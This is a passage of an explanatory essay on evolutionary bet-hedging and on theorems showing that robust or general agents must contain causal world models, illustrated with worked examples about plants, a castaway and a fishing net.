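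The specialists' higher average comes mostly from rare runs of wet years. After ten years the expected number of specialists is about 1.3 million, far more than the number of generalists, but almost four fifths of that figure comes from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are wet. The specialists outnumber the generalists only if at least eight of the ten years are wet, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who ranked the two by average growth would therefore name the wrong winner about 19 times in 20.

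The generalist is a bet-hedger as Overton and Sharkey (2021) define the term in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*. Its average fitness is lower than its rival's, but selection still favours it because its fitness varies less. Watching the two compete in ordinary years can also mislead. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* describes bet-hedging strategies as weaker competitors in moderate conditions but better able to cope with extremes.

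*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* objects to using the geometric mean to predict survival. A small population, for instance, can die out in a few bad years even if its long-run growth rate is above 1. One of the paper's examples also shows that too much caution can be harmful. A population can put its offspring in a safe habitat, where numbers fall by 2 per cent every year, or in a risky one, where they grow by 20 per cent in two years out of three and fall by 30 per cent in the other. Using only the safe habitat leads to a steady decline, and the geometric mean is highest when about 80 per cent of the offspring go to the risky one.

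### When the specialist wins

The result for wet and dry years depends on several features of the example. If every year is wet, the specialist quadruples each year and wins. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* reports that generalists are at a disadvantage in environments that are stable or fluctuate predictably. With the numbers above, the specialist has the higher geometric mean when more than about 73 per cent of years are wet.

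The specialist can also win if it can foresee dry years and avoid them. Suppose its seeds could detect a coming drought and stay dormant until it ended, losing only a tenth of their number. The population would then multiply by 4 in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones, for a geometric mean of about 1.90. A plant that detected the drought but couldn't respond to it would still suffer the full loss.

Bet-hedging also loses its advantage over specialisation if conditions fluctuate too often within a lifetime, according to *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*. If each generation spends half its life in wet conditions and half in dry ones, and its offspring from the two halves add up, the specialist multiplies by 2.05 every generation and beats the generalist. For other agents too, it matters whether results multiply or add up. A trader's returns multiply if they are all reinvested, as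 the plants' numbers do from one generation to the next, while gains and losses add up for a castaway who eats each day's catch.

A lineage can also cover both conditions without producing any generalists. Suppose a second type of plant multiplies by 4 in dry years and by 0.1 in wet ones. If half of every plant's offspring are of each type, the lineage multiplies by (4 + 0.1)/2 = 2.05 every year, wet or dry. This is faster than the generalist's 1.5, although no individual plant is broadly competent. Biologists call this diversified bet-hedging, as opposed to conservative bet-hedging, in which every individual is slightly worse than ideal in most conditions. So broad competence can help greatly in an uncertain environment, but this analysis doesn't prove that an individual needs it.

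### What a robust agent's choices reveal

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem showing that there is an optimal regulator of a system whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs even a broad understanding of its environment. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem is weaker than its famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

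A result by Richens and Everitt comes closer to showing that an uncertain environment requires broad competence. They prove that if an agent achieves the best possible expected utility (zero regret) under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility. A causal model specifies which variables in an environment affect which others, and with what probabilities.

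We can see how this works by returning to the castaway who can avoid storms by moving to a sheltered camp. Moving costs one day's food and being caught by a storm costs four, so the castaway should move if the chance of a storm is above 1/4. Suppose we announce that a storm will definitely come with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual. We raise q until the castaway decides to move, which happens at q = 1/6. If the usual chance of a storm is p, then

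1/6 + 5/6 × p = 1/4

so p is 1/10. We have learned how often storms usually come just by watching one decision change.

The castaway's choices can also reveal what causes what. Low barometer readings usually come with storms, but a castaway who learns that a bird has pushed the needle down should stay put, because the needle doesn't cause the weather. An agent that knew only that low readings and storms go together would move. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who transfers to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

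If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem also relies on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, as moving camp doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
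- The agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes.
- The agent knows what has changed.

The result also has exceptions in a few finely balanced environments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later extended it to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

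*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the last assumption on the list because real agents have to find out about changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that the assumption makes their result stronger, because coping with an unknown change is harder than coping with a known one and so requires at least the same knowledge. This seems right, but an agent in an uncertain environment also has to detect the change, and the theorem doesn't explain how it could.

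The post's other objection is that "world model" is a misleading name for what the observer recovers. The theorem concerns an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the agent has an internal representation of the world that it consults when deciding. This is a fair criticism of the name, though researchers already use it loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

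### New goals in the same environment

The 2024 theorem is about one goal in many altered environments, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent can see the state and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

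From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a castaway's fishing net comes up full 30 per cent of the time. Before casting it ten times, the castaway chooses one of two goals, to fill it at most k times or to fill it more than k times. A capable castaway picks "more than" when k is 2 and "at most" when k is 3, so we can infer that about three casts in ten succeed. Longer sequences give a more accurate estimate. If the true success rate is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for sequences of 51 steps with a perfect agent, or 101 steps with an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one.

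The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not have to learn about unlikely transitions at all. This is a serious gap in an uncertain environment, because a once-in-a-century drought could kill a castaway who manages well in every other year.

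They also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals depend only on what happens immediately after its next action. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, their agents always failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

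Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment. For example, a castaway whose barometer always works can plan for any goal without knowing whether the needle causes storms or storms move the needle, but the direction of causation matters once a bird can interfere with the barometer.

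### Later versions of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit exists because an agent that has to choose between two opposite goals, as with the fishing net, can toss a coin and succeed at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing anything about nets.

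*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks. But Nayebi stresses that the agent has to learn only the distinctions those tasks test. For example, a castaway tested only on fishing wouldn't have to learn about medicine.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can carry out a limited set of intentions, such as picking up a block. Such agents must have a partial model, which covers only the situations and actions that matter for those intentions. In tests with tabletop robots, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because there were fewer possibilities to search. An agent may therefore do better with less knowledge if knowing everything would slow its planning.

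### Knowing and being able

None of these theorems proves that an uncertain environment requires broad competence. They assume an agent already succeeds across a wide range of changes or goals, and show what it must then know. An agent that survives by doing one thing well may not satisfy that assumption.

Knowledge doesn't guarantee competence either. Richens and Everitt prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to identify policies with low regret for any goal that depends on the modelled variables. But identifying a policy may take more computation than the agent can manage. In principle the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has just learned them plays badly. Khetarpal and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a perfect model of its surroundings but only limited search, and it failed badly at stacking blocks when it misjudged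 which actions were worth considering.

An agent may also know the best policy but be physically unable to carry it out, like a person who can't follow a gibbon through the trees. A model also covers only its own environment, so someone who understands one island completely may be helpless on the next.

### Getting by with less

An agent can change its surroundings so that it meets fewer conditions, instead of learning to cope with all of them. If a farmer watered the wet-year plants in every drought, every year would be wet for them and the specialist would win. Ashby's law allows for this, since a roof or an irrigation ditch acts as a buffer and reduces the variety of responses the agent needs. Building one may take considerable skill, but the agent needs that skill only once and can hire someone who has it.

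An agent can also protect itself against conditions it handles badly. Some desert plants spread their germination over days, months or years, so that a single drought can't kill all their seeds. Suppose the wet-year specialist, unable to foresee droughts, lets half its seeds germinate each year and keeps the rest dormant, again losing a tenth of the dormant ones. Its population then multiplies by 2.45 in wet years and 0.5 in dry ones. The average falls from 2.05 to about 1.48, but the geometric mean rises from 0.63 to about 1.11, so the population grows. It still does worse than the generalist, which multiplies by 1.5. But if an even spread of skills is as hard to acquire as Armstrong assumed, such a generalist may not exist.

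Finally, one skill may work in all the conditions the agent is likely to face. (It needn't work in all conceivable conditions, which the no-free-lunch theorem suggests is unrealistic.) *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. Suppose two islands have identical-looking forks in the path, with water to the left on one island and to the right on the other. An agent that reliably finds water on both must remember something that tells it which island it is on. If it takes the wrong path at most 10 per cent of the time on each, it goes left at least 90 per cent of the time on one island and at most 10 per cent on the other, so the probability that it has certain memories must differ between the islands by at least 80 percentage points. Yamin and colleagues prove this in general for environments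 that require different actions in the same state. But if some action is good in both environments, the agent may not need to know which one it is in, just as an agent that can dig a well at the fork can get water on either island.
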